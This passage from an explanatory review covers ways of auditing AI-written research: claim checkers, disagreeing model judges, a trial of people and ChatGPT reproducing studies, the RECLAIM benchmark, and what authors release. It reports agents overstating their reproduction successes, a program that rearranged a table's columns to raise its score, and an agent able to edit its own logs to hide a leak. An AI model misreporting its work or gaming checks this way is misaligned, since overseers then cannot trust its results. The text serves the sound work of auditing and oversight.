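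*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) proposes something similar in a system called XCIENTIST. The system stores the passages that motivated each design choice so that an auditor can return to them, and it classifies records as supported, drifted or unverifiable. If the evidence for one component is weak, it can repair the experiment or limit the conclusion to the method as a whole. Under the second option, a group in the deception experiment that never tested its classifier without the voting step could claim only that the full method works, not that voting helped.

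### Two judges and the same 30 papers

Many audits end in a language model's verdict, which depends on the model used. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 repeat GPT-6 Astra's integrity check on 30 submissions from the benchmark of 15 open problems. Astra had passed six submissions and Opus passed 12, and five submissions passed both checks.

Astra and Opus disagreed much less about individual questions than about whole papers, giving the same answer about 81% of the time. But a paper had to meet every criterion to pass, so one different answer could reverse its verdict. Each judge was also very consistent when it graded the same paper again, so repeating a judge would not have revealed the problem. No human experts settled the disagreements, so it is unclear whether Astra was too strict or Opus too lenient.

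Opus was most lenient towards agents built on models from Anthropic, its own developer. This could be favouritism, but the difference between developers was not statistically significant. The judges also ran in different software and had different access to files, which could explain part of the gap. A benchmark that publishes a pass rate should at least name the judge, and preferably report a second judge's result.

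A judge can also miss problems because it examines only a few numbers per paper. Astra's checklist had just two or three questions per paper about tracing numbers, and papers written by Claude Opus 5.5 met about 93% of its integrity criteria on average. The claim checker certified only 14% of the numbers in those papers, compared with 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Opus reports its headline numbers correctly and is less careful with the rest, but they have not labelled enough of its papers to confirm this.

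A vote among several judges doesn't always help. In the audit by Meng and colleagues, a program had rearranged a table's columns to get a better score, which broke the rules of the task. Only two of five model judges flagged it, so the majority vote cleared it, although the audit had counted the same trick as a violation in another system's paper. If each judge has a 40% chance of detecting a fault, independently of the others, a majority of five will detect it only about 32% of the time. For faults that most judges miss, it is better to have a person look at every case that any judge flags.

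### People and ChatGPT as reproducers

The best controlled comparison of people and AI at rerunning published work comes from the social sciences. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT lead and were not allowed to read the article, data or code themselves. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results with the original data and code, look for coding errors and propose further tests of the findings.

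| | People only (33 teams) | People assisted by ChatGPT (35 teams) | ChatGPT leading (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Teams using ChatGPT reproduced results about as often as teams without AI, but they found fewer than half as many major errors, defined as errors that could affect the claims under test, such as a wrongly defined variable. Differences in minor errors could be due to chance. Perhaps people examined the code less closely when ChatGPT was explaining it to them, though the trial did not test this.

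Teams found it much easier to reproduce a result than to find what was wrong with it. The organisers had deliberately included studies with known coding errors, and teams missed about 85% of these errors on average. The organisers had also reproduced the selected results of every study beforehand, which showed that the errors did not stop the code from producing the published numbers.

The trial took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so its figures for AI are badly out of date. Salunkhe and colleagues note that recent models score close to the maximum on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents rerun released code known to work. The finding about major errors may be out of date too, but a group that relies on AI to help review its code should test that before assuming it.

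### Reruns that fail for innocent reasons

A failed rerun is also hard to interpret. Meng and colleagues reran the submitted programs from 12 papers by each system and compared the scores with those in the papers. For The AI Scientist-v2, only 5 of the 12 papers matched. In four of the seven failures, the paper had taken its score from a different version of the program, a kind of misattribution that reruns are good at exposing. One paper reported 25.39, while the submitted program scored 22.79.

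In two other failures, the program searched for good settings only if a system variable was switched on. The auditors' computer had it set differently, so the program used default settings and in one case scored 22.34 instead of 26.26. AutoResearchClaw's reported scores also matched in only 5 of 12 papers, partly because some programs needed helper files that were missing from the submitted version. In such cases the code was not packaged properly, but the reported score may well have been real.

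### Agents that reproduce whole papers

*RECLAIM*, which Salunkhe and colleagues published in September 2026, tests whether agents can do this work without prepared instructions. It contains 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, the researchers chose one result that supports the main claim and set in advance how closely the agent had to match it. One target is 79.42% accuracy in classifying satellite images. The agent received the paper and whatever its authors had released, then had to install the software, run the experiment and decide how to use a fixed amount of computing time.

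The best agent's rate was 41% with everything released and 27% when the agent had to train the model itself. The best rate without any code was 15%. The test left out Claude, GPT and Gemini agents because of their cost, so the strongest agents available would probably do better.

The agents' reports of their own success were unreliable. They claimed 128 reproductions in 400 attempts, but Claude Sonnet 5, which graded the attempts from their logs and outputs, confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and had 10 confirmed, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 when 27 of its attempts had succeeded. The most common error, found in 63 attempts, was writing the method from scratch without checking any part of it against numbers in the paper.

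In another 76 attempts, the agent carried out the right experiment but got a number outside the permitted range. The agent may have made a subtle mistake, or the mismatch may come from chance, different hardware or an error in the paper. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions for comparison, so they could not tell which of these was the cause, and a failure is therefore much less informative than a success, as with the claim checker.

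Most of the confirmed reproductions were also not independent of the original code. In 58 of the 73, the agent ran the authors' own main program. This confirms that the program produces the published number, but it would repeat any silent error in the program. Rewriting the method from the paper would avoid copying such an error, but every agent did worst at that task.

An agent's attempt to reproduce a paper cost $12.21 on average, or $66 for each confirmed reproduction. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average of about $365 per study for reproductions at ten leading economics journals, and about $750 per article for the American Economic Association's data checks. The fields and the work differ, so these figures don't show that agents are better value. But at $12 per attempt, a conference could afford to have an agent try to reproduce every accepted paper with released code and send the failures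 to a person.

### What authors have to release

Most of these audits depend on files that outsiders often can't get. Only 38% of the research systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed had released seeds, execution traces, or both. Seeds alone help someone repeat a run, but they don't show how many other runs the agent discarded. The survey therefore proposes a reviewer checklist of the minimum evidence an author should supply for each kind of failure.

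Luo and colleagues observed in 2025 that journals and conferences mainly judge the finished paper and only sometimes look at the code. They recommend requiring complete traces and code for any paper produced by an AI system. Some economics journals already do part of this for papers by people. They require authors to submit their data and code, and the journals pay someone to check them.

Machine learning conferences have relied more on disclosure. Agents4Science required one checklist on methods and ethics, adapted from NeurIPS, and another on how much of each research stage AI had done. Bianchi and colleagues recommend that journals adopt a similar checklist. Such a checklist helps readers judge how much to worry about AI involvement, but it can't help them trace a number to its source. Many papers accepted at Agents4Science had no code that the *FABSCORE* audit could examine. Salunkhe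 and colleagues used an AI model to classify 687 NeurIPS 2025 papers and found that 13% had released no code, so the conference evidently didn't require it for acceptance. Some venues may have tightened their rules since then.

Requiring traces would create practical problems. The claim checker could not process 33 of the 135 submissions to the benchmark of open problems, nearly all because their files were too large for the available storage or took too long to search. Traces can also contain private data or passwords, which authors would have to remove without deleting the evidence.

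A dishonest author could also hide a leak by editing the trace before submitting it, and so could an agent with permission to change its own logs. Luo and colleagues themselves edited traces to match the leaks they had planted. A trace is therefore much stronger evidence if the service that runs the agent stores it, or at least records its hash during the run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest an easier step for honest authors, which is to insert the paper's numbers automatically from clearly labelled result files. Nobody would then copy 70.0 into the table by hand, and an auditor could follow that cell back to its run.
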